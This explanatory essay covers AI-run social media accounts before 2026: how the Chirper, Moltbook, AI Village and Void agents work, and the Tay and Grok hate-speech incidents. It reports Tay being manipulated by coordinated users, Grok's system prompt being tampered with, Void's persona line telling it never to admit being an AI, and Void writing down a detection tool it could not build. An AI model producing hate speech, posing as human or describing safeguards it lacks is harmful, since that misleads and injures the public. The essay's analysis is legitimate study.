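# AI accounts on public social media before 2026

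## How an AI account works and what records it leaves

An AI account is a social network account where a program writes the posts. The operator, a person or organisation, sets up the account, pays for it and can normally switch it off. In most of the well-known cases, the program is a large language model (LLM), which has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next and can therefore continue almost any text it receives. Some AI accounts post among people on ordinary networks such as X, while others post on agent-only forums, where only AI accounts may post and people are invited to watch.

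Four ventures have left the fullest records:

- April 2023: Chirper opened, a network resembling X on which an LLM ran every account. By that summer it had more than 45,000 of them, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023).
- 17 June 2024: Truth Terminal, a bot by the researcher Andy Ayrey, published its first post on X, by the date that Know Your Meme gives. It became famous that autumn through a memecoin, a crypto token with no product behind it.
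- 1 April 2025: the charity AI Digest started the AI Village. Binksmith, in *Introducing the AI Village*, describes four AI systems with a computer each, a group chat and orders to raise money for charity.
- 27 or 28 January 2026: the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, whom DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) names as the founder, opened Moltbook, an agent-only forum in the style of Reddit. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) gives the earlier date and Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, the later one.

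### Scripted bots and agents

Programs were posting on social networks long before LLMs could. A scripted bot follows rules its programmer wrote in advance, such as sending a certain reply when a post contains a certain word. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) call such condition-action designs "reactive" and report that their main weakness is that they can act only in situations the designer anticipated.

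*Are you in a Masquerade?* points out that a short prompt is enough to start an LLM account, whereas older networks of bots needed elaborate rules and fixed roles. Unlike a scripted bot's rules, though, a prompt doesn't let the operator or anyone else work out what the account will post.

An LLM that does more than answer questions is usually called an "agent", but the word has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, which stresses doing tasks independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic's, which stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. For social media, a workable minimum is an LLM that runs in a loop, choosing an action such as posting or browsing on each turn and receiving the result on the next. Chirper's accounts and the AI Village's fit that description, but Truth Terminal fits it less well. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic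 AI, and Data Commons*, Ayrey wonders whether "the agent" is the model, the ideas in its output or the bot, given that Ayrey picks which branches of the output to follow.

### One cycle of posting

Marta is an invented example of an AI account, whose operator describes the character as a retired lighthouse keeper who grows tomatoes. The account does nothing until something, usually a timer, starts the program that surrounds the model. Moltbook's installation file included an instruction for agents to check in at intervals of four hours or more (Willison, 2026, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*). For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on the site with a twenty-minute timer.

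The surrounding program then assembles a prompt, the text that the model will continue. The prompt includes the operator's instructions and the backstory, a description of the character. Backstories are often short. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) report an average of 192 tokens (word pieces) on Chirper. A short backstory can still have a large effect. Wilson and colleagues gave four of their agents the same model and the same files, except for the file describing the character. The agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while the agent told to explain everything fully averaged 261.

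Stored memory, the notes or past posts that the program keeps outside the model, comes next. *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour* (He, Wallis and colleagues, 2024) describes a database on Chirper that held each account's biography, past posts and past actions, from which the program fetched whatever was most relevant to the task. For Marta, that might be the biography and the last few posts about tomatoes.

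The prompt also has to list the actions the model can choose from. A Chirper account could write a post, search the web, or look up posts that mentioned it, matched a query, were trending or came from accounts it followed. It also received a mixed feed of other accounts' posts, and the model had to choose a response to some of them, such as liking the post or following its author.

The model replies only with text. If the text names an action on the menu, the surrounding program carries it out and puts the result into a new prompt. The AI Village works the same way with a much longer menu. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that the model's reply might specify a click at certain coordinates. A server then performs the click and takes a screenshot, which goes into the next prompt. On Chirper the model also wrote a "thought" for each decision. These thoughts are useful to researchers,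 but they are also output from the same model and may not be the reasons for its decisions.

If the choice is to post, the program sends the text to the site, or first to a person for approval. It then saves what the next cycle will need. Marta's program saves the new post. A Moltbook agent saves at least the time of its last visit, so that it doesn't check the site again too soon.

### How old posts carry a project forward

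Running a model does not change it, so any continuity between runs has to come through the prompt.

Suppose Marta posts "Sowed the tomatoes today" on Monday. On Thursday the program puts that post back into the prompt. A gardener's diary with that entry would likely continue with something about seedlings, so the model writes a post about them, which the program also stores. After a month the account has a tomato project with a history and an obvious next step, though each run of the model lasted only a moment. If the program loses Monday's post, the model may well write another post about sowing the tomatoes.

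Some agent software uses written notes as the agent's memory. OpenClaw, the assistant software for which Schlicht made Moltbook, ships with a default character file that contains the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files are your memory." In the AI Village, an agent gets a prompt after every 40 actions to write down what to keep. These notes are added to the older ones, and when they grow too long, the agent has to shorten them, which loses some details. Binksmith reports that an agent's notes sometimes stop mentioning that it has a Twitter account, and the agent never tweets again.

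*Generative Agents* (2023), the classic test of how much memory matters, put 25 LLM characters in a simulated town and scored how believable they were. The full system scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without "reflection", the step that draws conclusions from earlier notes, and 25.6 without planning as well. Removing memory too lowered the score to 21.2, the largest single drop. Characters with memory still sometimes failed to retrieve the right event or embellished what they remembered.

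The evidence from a live site is less clear. Wilson and colleagues ran four agents on Moltbook, two free to act as they chose and two told to be cautious, and gave one agent in each pair memory. Of the free agents, the one with memory posted in eight of the site's communities and the one without posted in five. Of the cautious agents, the one with memory posted in four and the one without posted in eleven. With one agent per condition and one week of data, these differences could easily be noise. It is also doubtful that memory was fully off. The software kept the same session running from one timer signal to the next, and every visit began by fetching replies to the agent's own posts, which restored part of what the researchers had wiped.

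Any AI account can use that last route, because it can reread its own public posts. Other accounts can read them too. Clark, in *Into the mist*, calls Moltbook a "shared, read/write scratchpad" and asks how agents might use it to influence newcomers with no history.

Stored posts can also make an account drift from its character. Hashemi and Macy found that Chirper accounts' posts resembled their backstories less over time, and they take this as a sign of influence from other accounts. The growing number of stored posts may also contribute, since the backstory stays fixed at a couple of hundred tokens.

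### Five decisions behind the word "autonomous"

People who call an account autonomous usually mean that nobody typed its posts. The term doesn't specify who set the goal, wrote the character, approved each post, held the passwords and the money, or could stop the account. Suppose this post appears under Marta's name: "The lighthouse roof fund has reached $400. Help us get to $500 by Friday." Here are three invented operators who could be behind it.

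| | Ana's account | Ben's account | Carla's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Ana set it in a message on Monday | The model picked it when Ben asked for one | Nobody set it; it grew out of earlier posts |
| Character | A stranger wrote the template Ana copied | Ben wrote it | Carla wrote it |
| Approval | Nobody saw the post first | Ben chose it from three drafts | Nobody saw the post first |
| Passwords and money | The program has the password; a charity gets the donations | Ben holds both | The site's owner has the password; Carla gets the donations |
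| Stopping it | Ana or the network can | Ben or the network can | The site's owner can; Carla can only watch |

Ben's program chose its own goal but could not publish anything without him. Ana gave her program its goal, and it published whatever it wrote. I doubt we can sensibly say which program is more autonomous.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a five-level scale, with each level named after the human user's role. Near the top, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults only at risky or failed steps. At the top, the user is an observer, with activity logs and an off switch. The scale covers approval and stopping well but is less useful for describing who chose the goal or wrote the character. The paper's list of open problems includes approvals that become meaningless because the approver has stopped paying attention.

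Real accounts, like the invented ones, vary in how much people control them. In the AI Village, the organisers usually set a new goal each Monday, though in some weeks they let the agents choose. They also set up the agents' Google accounts and pay running costs of about $10,000 a month. They later added a rule that agents need approval before contacting people who have not written to them first. Truth Terminal could not post without Ayrey's input, according to *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). Ayrey also held the log-ins, but told the Daily Dot in 2024 that he did not post from the account himself. Both statements can be true if he chose among the model's drafts. On Chirper, people wrote the characters and could then only watch them.

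DW reported the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that some owners of Moltbook agents told them to post about whatever they wanted, while others set the topic. *When Agents Talk* (2026) puts more weight on the files in which owners define an agent's beliefs, style and subjects, and likens the result to a "programmable persona". Willison warned that whoever controlled Moltbook could redirect all the agents at once, because they fetched fresh instructions from its server on every visit.

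### What the records can show

Operators' reports are one of five kinds of record from which outsiders learn about AI accounts. These reports, such as Ayrey's interviews and Binksmith's description of the AI Village, cover settings that nobody else can see. But outsiders can rarely check them, and operators have reasons to make their projects sound interesting. Other kinds of evidence can also include what operators report. For example, He and colleagues' description of Chirper's posting cycle is based partly on what the company told them.

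The posts, follows and likes that a site records can show patterns across thousands of accounts but not who controlled any one of them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* covers 175,036 Moltbook accounts and notes that its data cannot show whether a given account acted alone, followed a person's directions or had a person typing.

Li tried to solve this problem using the timing of posts. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in should disturb the rhythm. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li reads as human influence. The measure assumes that agents post nearly every time they run. An agent that runs on a perfect timer but posts at random on one run in four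 would score about 0.87 with no person involved, so the 15.3% probably underestimates the share of accounts that ran by themselves.

A case history reconstructs one episode from posts, press reports and market prices. It can show the order of events and who did what, but not how often such episodes happen or whether the outcome would have been different without the AI. In the Truth Terminal case, it is important that a person created the token, as Tech Policy Press points out. The public record can also be incomplete, because posts can be deleted. Ayrey told the Daily Dot that he had deleted two of the bot's posts.

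Logged trials record what went into each prompt and what the model did next, so they can show step by step where a project went wrong. They are weak evidence about AI accounts in general, because they cover few agents and the organisers keep changing the conditions. For instance, any viewer could write to the AI Village's agents in their group chat until August 2025. The volume of records is also a problem. For its *Season 1 Recap*, AI Digest had 60 hours of footage on each of five channels, and its staff relied on automatic summaries to find the patterns.

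Covert experiments put AI accounts among people without telling them that an AI runs the account and for whom. They can show how people treat an account they believe is human, but not how the same people would have treated it if it were labeled as AI. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from the message board 4chan and released bots there that used it. Fortune (2022) reported that nine of them made 15,000 posts in a day. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that Kilcher had experimented on the board's users without informing them, and without consent or oversight.

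## Labelled bots: Tay, the bot-only subreddits, Grok and Void

r/SubredditSimulator, a Reddit forum written entirely by bots, opened almost eight years before Chirper. Know Your Meme's *Subreddit Simulator* dates the launch to 6 June 2015. The creator, a Reddit administrator who goes by Deimorz, gave each bot the text of one subreddit (a Reddit forum with its own topic) and had it write posts and comments from that material. The joke depended on readers knowing that the accounts were bots.

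### Two subreddits that people could only watch

The bots of 2015 used a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based only on the text just before it. Suppose a forum contains three sentences: "my cat hates the vet", "the vet sold me a car" and "the car needs my attention". The program counts how often each word follows another. "Vet" follows "the" twice and "car" follows it once, so after "the" the program picks "vet" two times in three. It could produce "my cat hates the car needs my attention". Every pair of neighbouring words in that sentence occurs in the source, but the sentence changes subject halfway because, as Coding Horror's *Markov and You* explains, a Markov chain has no memory of earlier states.

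People enjoyed the posts' abrupt changes of subject. The Daily Dot's *Behold the recursive weirdness of a subreddit made entirely of bots* (2015) describes a post that starts with a pizzeria, moves on to parasites fighting over the solar system and ends with sandwiches in a pneumatic tube. By late August the forum had more than 200 bots and nearly 70,000 subscribers. A new post appeared at 58 minutes past every hour, and every three minutes a bot could comment on the newest one.

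Readers also liked to recognise the real Reddit in the nonsense, including its hostility. In the launch week, Vice found the bots shaming fat people and attacking Reddit's chief executive, Ellen Pao, presumably because Reddit's users were doing both. The Daily Dot noted that the bots didn't really interact even when they replied to each other, because each one drew its words from its own subreddit.

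Deimorz wanted to keep the bots inside their forum. People had to discuss them in a separate subreddit, and Deimorz deliberately made the published code awkward to run, warning that such bots could annoy people elsewhere. 9Gag, a site that reposts material from Reddit, still picked up one post automatically, without the forum's explanation that the posters were bots. The Daily Dot reports that 9Gag's commenters were very confused.

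In 2019 a user called disumbrationist built r/SubSimulatorGPT2, which replaced the Markov chains with GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI. In the post *What is this?*, disumbrationist describes collecting up to about 500,000 comments for each subreddit and fine-tuning (further training) a separate copy of GPT-2 on them. Each comment in the training text included its own ID and the ID of whatever it answered, so that the model could learn how replies relate to what came before. The project eventually covered 130 subreddits.

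To make a thread, a script picked a subreddit at random and had that subreddit's model write a post. It then gave the post to other models, with a marker showing that a comment should come next. When a model replied to a comment, its prompt contained only the original post and that comment. These bots could therefore respond to each other's words. The A.V. Club's *Turns out a Reddit filled entirely with bots* described the result as eerily familiar, including its circuitous arguments.

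The replies got less coherent as threads got deeper, so the operator limited the number of levels. The prompt never included what an account had written in earlier threads. The bots also couldn't choose to pursue anything, because the script determined which bot wrote, when, and in reply to whom. In January 2020 disumbrationist switched to a single larger model trained on all the subreddits together, but did not mention any memory between threads.

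After ChatGPT came out, Rickard announced turing.social, a small forerunner of Chirper that welcomed automated accounts, in *Turing Social*. The site was a weekend experiment that used a modified copy of Mastodon, an open-source network resembling Twitter. People could connect a program or paste in a model's text by hand. Rickard cut the site off from other Mastodon servers, most of which wouldn't want such content anyway, and set strict posting limits to prevent spam. The announcement suggests that bots might answer each other there but doesn't report that any did.

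### Tay

Microsoft's Tay was a riskier design because strangers could talk to it. Microsoft launched the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) describes its character as a 19-year-old American girl. Microsoft already ran a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, that about 40 million people used, and wondered whether the idea would work in a very different culture. On Tay's website, the company promised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*).

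Within hours, Tay was repeating racist messages and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The Intercept (2025) describes posts that praised Hitler and called the Holocaust made up. Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours. On 30 March, it accidentally put the bot back online during testing and had to shut it down again after some tweets about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

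Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) explains that the company had built filters, studied users and stress-tested the bot, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability". Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack but did not name the vulnerability, so it is unclear how Tay failed. If the bot mostly repeated users' messages, a better filter on repeated text might have been enough. If hostile messages changed what it later wrote to other people, the plan to let it learn from the public was itself the problem. eWeek's wording suggests that both happened. Microsoft's promise to fix a "specific vulnerability" sounds like a response to the repetition problem, but the company also wrote that it had expected Tay to improve through contact with more people, and that kind of learning would let hostile messages affect its later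 replies.

### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies on X when a user tags the account @grok. Of the 169,137 requests to Grok that *Asking Grok* (2026) covers, 79.8% were replies in existing threads. The model therefore receives other people's posts as well as the system prompt, which contains xAI's standing instructions.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an employee changed Grok's system prompt to dictate an answer on a political subject, according to BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated*. Users who had asked about other things then got replies about a "white genocide" in South Africa, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process and that the company had reversed it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames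 Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) dates that statement to Thursday 15 May, so the change lasted less than two days.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to check changes more strictly and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too, as The Decoder (2025) points out. The Intercept notes that the company never explained who had made the May change or how. Some of Grok's replies claimed that its creators had told it to treat the genocide as real, but a model can invent an account of its instructions as easily as anything else. Riedl, an expert whom 404 Media interviewed, thought that faulty fine-tuning could also have made Grok overuse a newly learned pattern. Nothing xAI has published rules that out, though the company's explanation is simpler and fits the sudden start.

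The July incident has several possible explanations. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PolitiFact. On 8 July the account praised Hitler and started calling itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Indicator mentioned the two events together, placing them two days apart.

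xAI blamed different lines. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions for interpreting users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI identified through "ablations", tests that remove one part at a time to find which part causes the trouble. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

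The instruction to match tone could do damage. If someone posts an antisemitic joke and a friend tags Grok underneath, a reply that matches the tone is another antisemitic joke. That reply joins the thread, so Grok has two such jokes to match the next time someone tags it.

The three lines also show a limit to the openness xAI had promised in May. Reporters found a suspicious line in the published prompt, but the instructions xAI eventually blamed had come in through another part of its code, so the published file was apparently not everything the model received.

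Musk gave two more explanations, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. These explanations are compatible, because a model trained on ugly text could also have been told to match the thread, and users could have supplied that thread. But each problem needs a different fix. xAI removed the old code, while Musk hoped the next model would be better.

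### Did Grok repeat Tay's failure?

Many reports in July 2025 said or implied that Grok had failed in the same way as Tay. The Independent called Grok the latest in "a long line" of bots turned evil by exposure to the internet, and named Tay as one of the first. A researcher named Hall told Michigan Public that such failures are a chronic problem with machine-learning chatbots. Julia Stoyanovich, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, was more careful. She said the technology had changed, but hate speech will still appear unless someone deliberately guards against it.

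| | Tay, March 2016 | Grok, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it ran | Under 24 hours, plus a brief return | Under two days | 16 hours |
| Did users provoke it? | Yes | No, unrelated questions set it off | Yes, in some threads |
| How users' words got in | Tay repeated them and learned from them | They made little difference | Grok read the thread and matched its tone |
| Had the operator just changed the instructions? | No sign of it | Yes, an employee did so without approval | Yes, old lines came back by mistake |
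| Company's explanation | A coordinated attack on an overlooked weakness | An unauthorised change | A faulty update |

The comparison is wrong for May, because someone with access to Grok's prompt added the subject of "white genocide" to it. Users did not cause the replies or teach Grok the subject.

The comparison between Tay and Grok is about half right for July. Both bots were meant to be entertaining or engaging, and hostile users helped produce the worst posts from each. Neither company stopped the posts before they appeared. Tay's filters missed them, and according to Indicator, X took a full day to start filtering Grok's replies for hate speech before posting them. A working check on finished replies would have caught many of these posts from both bots, whatever the cause.

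The operator's role was new in Grok's case. People had surely been trying to provoke Grok before 7 July, but that night xAI's code changed. The change affected every thread at once, which no group of Twitter users could have done with Tay. If xAI's account is right, a hostile user could affect only the thread that Grok was reading, whereas Tay's design made it possible for one person's abuse to turn up in a conversation with someone else. Microsoft withdrew Tay, while Musk released Grok 4 on 9 July, a release that PolitiFact says was already planned.

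### Void

Void, an account on the social network Bluesky in 2025, had the lasting memory that the subreddit bots lacked. Its operator is Cameron Pfiffer of Letta, which makes software for agents with stored memory. Void ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its core directive was "Just exist." *AI Agents on (in?) the Atmosphere* (Swift, 2026) points out that Bluesky suits such projects because programs can read and post there freely.

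Pfiffer published the code together with copies of the bot's state. One copy, *Update void*, shows the full prompt on 7 August 2025. By then the system held 33,146 past messages and 24,481 archived notes, all of which the model could search. Some notes were always in the prompt, including the persona, the rules of conduct and a summary of the current mood on the network. Notes on individual users were kept in separate blocks, which Void was supposed to load when it encountered that user and detach afterwards to save money. *void*, a README that the model wrote for the project, also lists daily, monthly and yearly journals.

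Void kept a queue of unfinished requests and a list of ideas for posts. When an analysis of how many grapes people eat attracted some interest, Void stored a reminder to turn the findings into a public post, including the distinction between "potential" and "practical" consumption.

Void's memory also had many faults. In early August the tool for writing notes about users kept failing, and the list of known bots contains one account five times. Void wrote several blog posts in response to one request. A worse problem, described in the README, was that the step that summarises old conversations mistook archived notes for current instructions, so old material could take over new replies.

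Pfiffer disclosed the bot thoroughly. The persona describes Void as a digital entity and names Pfiffer as its administrator, and the README lists whom to contact. Underwood (2026), in *The marionette theater of AI*, calls the account "very candidly nonhuman", with its abstract wording and lack of emoji. Yet the prompt opens with the instruction "Never state that you are an AI" and tells the model that it is a real person. This is probably stock text from the software. The persona is written to override all other instructions, which may be why Void still presented itself as artificial. Bluesky did not enforce disclosure. Swift describes its bot labels as opt-in and the norms as unsettled.

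Many users treated Void as a curiosity or a service. They asked for blog posts and analyses of their own profiles, and one offered to build it a robotic hand. Others tried to change it. A user on X asked for administrator privileges and offered to set it free, and Void accused another in its notes of planting contradictions to test its memory. The persona was read-only, and Void's prompt included an instruction to refuse changes from anyone but Pfiffer.

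The rules of conduct were easier to influence. *The Architecture of a Social Agent*, an essay Void wrote at Pfiffer's request, claims that the bot can modify them only with administrator approval. But the August file credits several rules to other users, from a correction of Void's Dutch to an order to stop work on a project. Pfiffer may have approved them all, but the file doesn't show this. Void was a little like Tay in this respect, but it had the great advantage of storing what it took from users as text, often with the user's name attached, which Pfiffer could read and delete.

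Two accounts that answer every reply can go on replying to each other forever, and Void accumulated rules to prevent this. One limited it to three replies to a suspected bot. Another required it to leave a loop, then mute the other account and inform Pfiffer. A later, temporary rule required it to ignore bots altogether. The code could also cut its response rate to 10% for listed accounts.

Void also had a long exchange with Grok on X about cosmology and AI. Pfiffer called it "vapid", and Void recorded a rule against such conversations. At a user's request, Void also noted that it would develop a program to detect whether anyone had replaced its model with Grok, but none of its listed tools would have let it write or run one. A reader of the notes could easily mistake the plan for a safeguard.

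People disagreed about whether they wanted even clearly labelled bots around. Underwood found Void funny and quotes a Bluesky user, Daniel Lowd, who in February 2026 compared the mix of people and bots there to Sesame Street. Another user, Eugene Vinitsky, thought it distasteful for bots to pretend to be human and have feelings. That objection applies less to Void than to accounts that post at length about their journey to consciousness, which also made Underwood wince.

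### What the operators left out

Neither Microsoft nor xAI said how many offensive posts its bot had published, or out of how many. Without those figures, nobody can tell what share of Grok's replies the July update affected. The replies that made the news were seen unusually widely, since the median reply in *Asking Grok* got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies.

The companies' explanations are also hard to test. Microsoft did not disclose the vulnerability in Tay. xAI identified three lines but did not report how often Grok went wrong with and without each one, and outsiders can't rerun the July code to find out. The problem is milder for the bot-only subreddits. Their operators explained the methods well, but people shared the funniest threads, which make the bots look better than a random sample of their output would.

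Void's records are far more open, but they don't show what the bot meant to its users. Pfiffer, who blogs as Cameron, introduced Void in July 2025 as a bot that "develops genuine relationships with users". Its notes on users cannot confirm that, since many consist of a handle and a line or two about politics or dogs. The README doesn't mention that Void's persona instructions required it to refuse anyone who asked to see another user's notes, while the public repository displayed notes on dozens of users by name.

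## Chirper: how accounts chose their company

On Chirper, the model chose whom to follow, like or answer from what the site showed it, whereas on r/SubSimulatorGPT2 a script decided which bot answered which. Chirper therefore left a very large record of whom LLM accounts interact with when nobody chooses for them.

### Opening and growth

Alex Taylor and Stephan Minos, who both had a background in technical start-ups, launched Chirper on 23 April 2023. In Kallay's *SOCIAL MEDIA FOR AI BOTS* (2023), Minos recalls that the two spent a weekend evening discussing what a society of AIs would look like and, after a drink or two, decided to build one. According to Chirper's blog, the conversation started with a complaint that AI was boring.

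Anyone who signed up could create up to ten characters. The person typed a handle and a short description, and the site's model filled in the name, picture, gender, traits and life story, as Analytics India Magazine's *Chirper Fixes Twitter's Problems By Removing Humans* explains. When Kallay described a fan of French fries, the model created "Sophie". So the model often wrote a character's backstory from only a sentence or two by a person.

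After that, people could only watch, with at least one exception. In *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) mention a feature that let creators direct their characters to comment on particular posts. They suspect it slightly affected their results.

The site grew fastest at the start. The records that He and colleagues received from the company include 9,380 accounts that had interacted with others by the end of the first week and 33,299 by the end of the fourth. Kallay reported more than 45,000 accounts on 2 June. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) counts about 74,900 up to late April 2024, so roughly 60% of the first year's accounts arrived in the first six weeks.

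About nine months after the launch, Chirper announced a change of direction in *From AI Social Network to Simulated AI World*. On the podcast Behind The Bots, the founders described Chirper Adventures, branching stories that people could send their characters into, with permanent consequences for the characters. They were also developing their own models for humour and argument, and accepted lower scores on tests of factual accuracy in exchange. Product Hunt's *What is Chirper AI?* describes the result as a world of characters that "live, work and play". Because Adventures let people influence what happened to a character, the early months are the best evidence of how accounts behaved on their own.

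### One turn and its feed

The founders told Kallay that the AI decided everything, including whom to interact with. But the site decided what the AI saw. After an account had taken an action such as a search, He and colleagues report, the site gathered posts from five sources, with up to ten from each:

- posts that the account had searched for, if it had searched
- posts that mentioned the account, if there were any
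- posts by accounts it followed
- popular posts
- random posts

The site then drew 20 posts at random from this pool, and the model picked one to three of them to react to. It could like a post, follow its author, or mention the author in a new post.

If all five sources are full for Marta, the invented lighthouse keeper, the pool holds 50 posts. The feed shows 20 of them, so on average each source supplies four, and eight come from accounts that Marta follows or that have mentioned Marta. If the program chose posts for Marta to react to at random instead of using the model, 40% of the reactions would still go to accounts with an existing tie.

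If Marta follows 25 of 10,000 accounts, those 25 are 0.25% of the population but supply a fifth of Marta's feed. When Marta reacts to one of them, that account may also mention Marta in return, which puts it in the feed again.

Four more posts come from Marta's last search. If the search was for "tomatoes", they are mostly in English and about tomatoes, so even choosing posts at random would favour both. This partly reflects the model's own preference, because it chose the search term, but that one choice has shaped a fifth of the feed before the model reacts to any post.

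A new account follows no one and has no mentions. Unless it searches, its pool contains only ten popular posts and ten random ones, and it sees all 20. Half of its first feed is therefore popular posts, which should push new accounts towards the same few authors.

The system may have changed during the year. Fadaei and colleagues describe a site that offered each account a few possible actions, usually drawn from recent activity, and kept a short summary of whether its past encounters with another account had gone well. GPT-3.5 ran most accounts in the first month, but the site moved to open-source models around July 2023.

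### How to measure a clique

Homophily is the tendency of similar accounts to be connected, as when Marta follows a seed merchant because both post about tomatoes. Social influence is the process by which connections make accounts more alike, as when the merchant starts posting about lighthouses after months of reading Marta's posts about them. In either case, an outsider who sees only the final network finds two connected accounts with similar posts.

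Modularity is one of two scores that describe how strongly a network divides into groups. It is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share that would fall there if the links were rearranged at random and every account kept the same number of links. With two equally active groups, half of all links would fall inside a group by chance. If 80% actually do, modularity is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

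Assortativity is that excess divided by the largest possible excess, which is 0.5 here, giving 0.6. It is 1 when every link joins accounts of the same kind, about 0 when links ignore the trait, and negative when links join accounts of different kinds more often than chance would. For a trait measured on a scale, such as a score from 0 to 100, assortativity is the correlation between the scores of linked accounts.

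### Groups by language, subject and style

Chirper's accounts divided most clearly by language. He and colleagues gave a clustering program 312,969 follows, likes, dislikes and mentions from the first 28 days, but not the posts. By the end it had found three groups, which largely matched the accounts' main languages. Assortativity was 0.81 and modularity 0.43. Chinese and Japanese accounts were the most separate, with an assortativity of 0.92, compared with 0.60 for English and Japanese accounts.

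On day 14 the two scores seem inconsistent, with an assortativity of 0.84 and a modularity of only 0.11. This is probably because one group held 16,155 of the 18,237 accounts. Most links would have fallen inside such a large group by chance, so the number of links within groups could not be much higher than chance would produce.

Subject matter divided the accounts much less. Among the 17,746 accounts that wrote mainly in English, the program found five groups on day 28. He and colleagues turned each account's posts into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and measured distances between vectors. Accounts were closer to the average of their own group than to the average of all English accounts, but only by 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations, depending on the week.

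The link was weaker still for pairs of accounts. The correlation between how often two accounts interacted and how far apart their posts were was r = −0.024 on day 7 and −0.013 on day 28. The negative sign means that accounts with similar posts interacted more. Distance between posts accounted for 0.06% of the variance in interaction on day 7 and 0.02% on day 28 (r²). Both correlations are statistically significant, but 17,746 accounts form about 157 million pairs, and with so many pairs almost any difference from zero is significant.

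The small r means that knowing how alike two accounts are barely helps predict whether they will interact. The accounts could still have had a strong preference for similar company, because nearly all of those pairs never interacted, and a correlation with something so rare is bound to be small. Part of the correlation may come from conversation itself. An account that mentions Marta in a reply about tomatoes has written a post about tomatoes, which makes the two accounts more alike.

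James He and colleagues conclude that the accounts mimic human homophily and could help social scientists simulate human groups. They disclose in the paper that James He co-founded a company that simulates consumers with groups of chatbots.

Hashemi and Macy studied a full year of Chirper, with 32,000 accounts and seven million English posts, and built their network from follows alone. Members of the same community were on average 1.22 times as similar to each other as to randomly chosen outsiders. The accounts grouped with similar accounts, as people do, but much less strongly. For 1,988 accounts with a clear political leaning, assortativity by politics was 0.13, against 0.58 in a human network. Accounts that had written toxic posts also grouped together less than people who had done so, with a score of 0.064 against 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks.

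Fadaei and colleagues looked for sorting by gender, which they treat as a style of writing that can change from week to week. They used GPT-4o-mini to score everything each account wrote in a week from 0 (masculine) to 100 (feminine), for 20,080 English-language accounts with at least 100 posts each. They checked the scorer on 1,000 human Twitter profiles, and it matched the recorded gender for 84% of them.

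Individual accounts' scores fluctuated a good deal, but accounts that followed each other had similar scores in every week of the year. In randomly rewired networks, this similarity, measured as assortativity, stayed near zero.

Gender is probably the wrong name for what brought these accounts together. GPT-4o-mini gave one account's week of posts about extreme sports a score of 20. Its explanations for its scores describe adventure and competition as masculine, and feelings and personal experiences as feminine. Two accounts that post about rock climbing will therefore get similar scores, and if they follow each other, their shared hobby is a simpler explanation than gender.

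### How much of this was the feed?

To test whether chance could explain the groups, He and colleagues shuffled the links 1,000 times, keeping each account's number of links the same, and reran the clustering program each time. The real network was more clearly divided into groups than almost all of the shuffled ones, so it is unlikely that the groups appeared only because some accounts had more links than others.

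Comparing the network with a shuffled one does not rule out the feed as a cause of the groups. Marta sees the same followed accounts on every turn, and a shuffled network does not reproduce that repeated exposure. A stricter baseline would take the feeds that Chirper served, choose reactions at random and measure how strongly the resulting network divided into groups.

Hashemi and Macy make a related objection, arguing that likes and comments have a built-in bias towards homophily, so they prefer to study follows. Studying follows helps, since an account can like another fifty times but needs to follow it only once. But the problem remains, because a model can follow only accounts that the site or its own searches show it. Their statement that Chirper's process "does not add any bias" to the accounts' decisions is therefore too strong.

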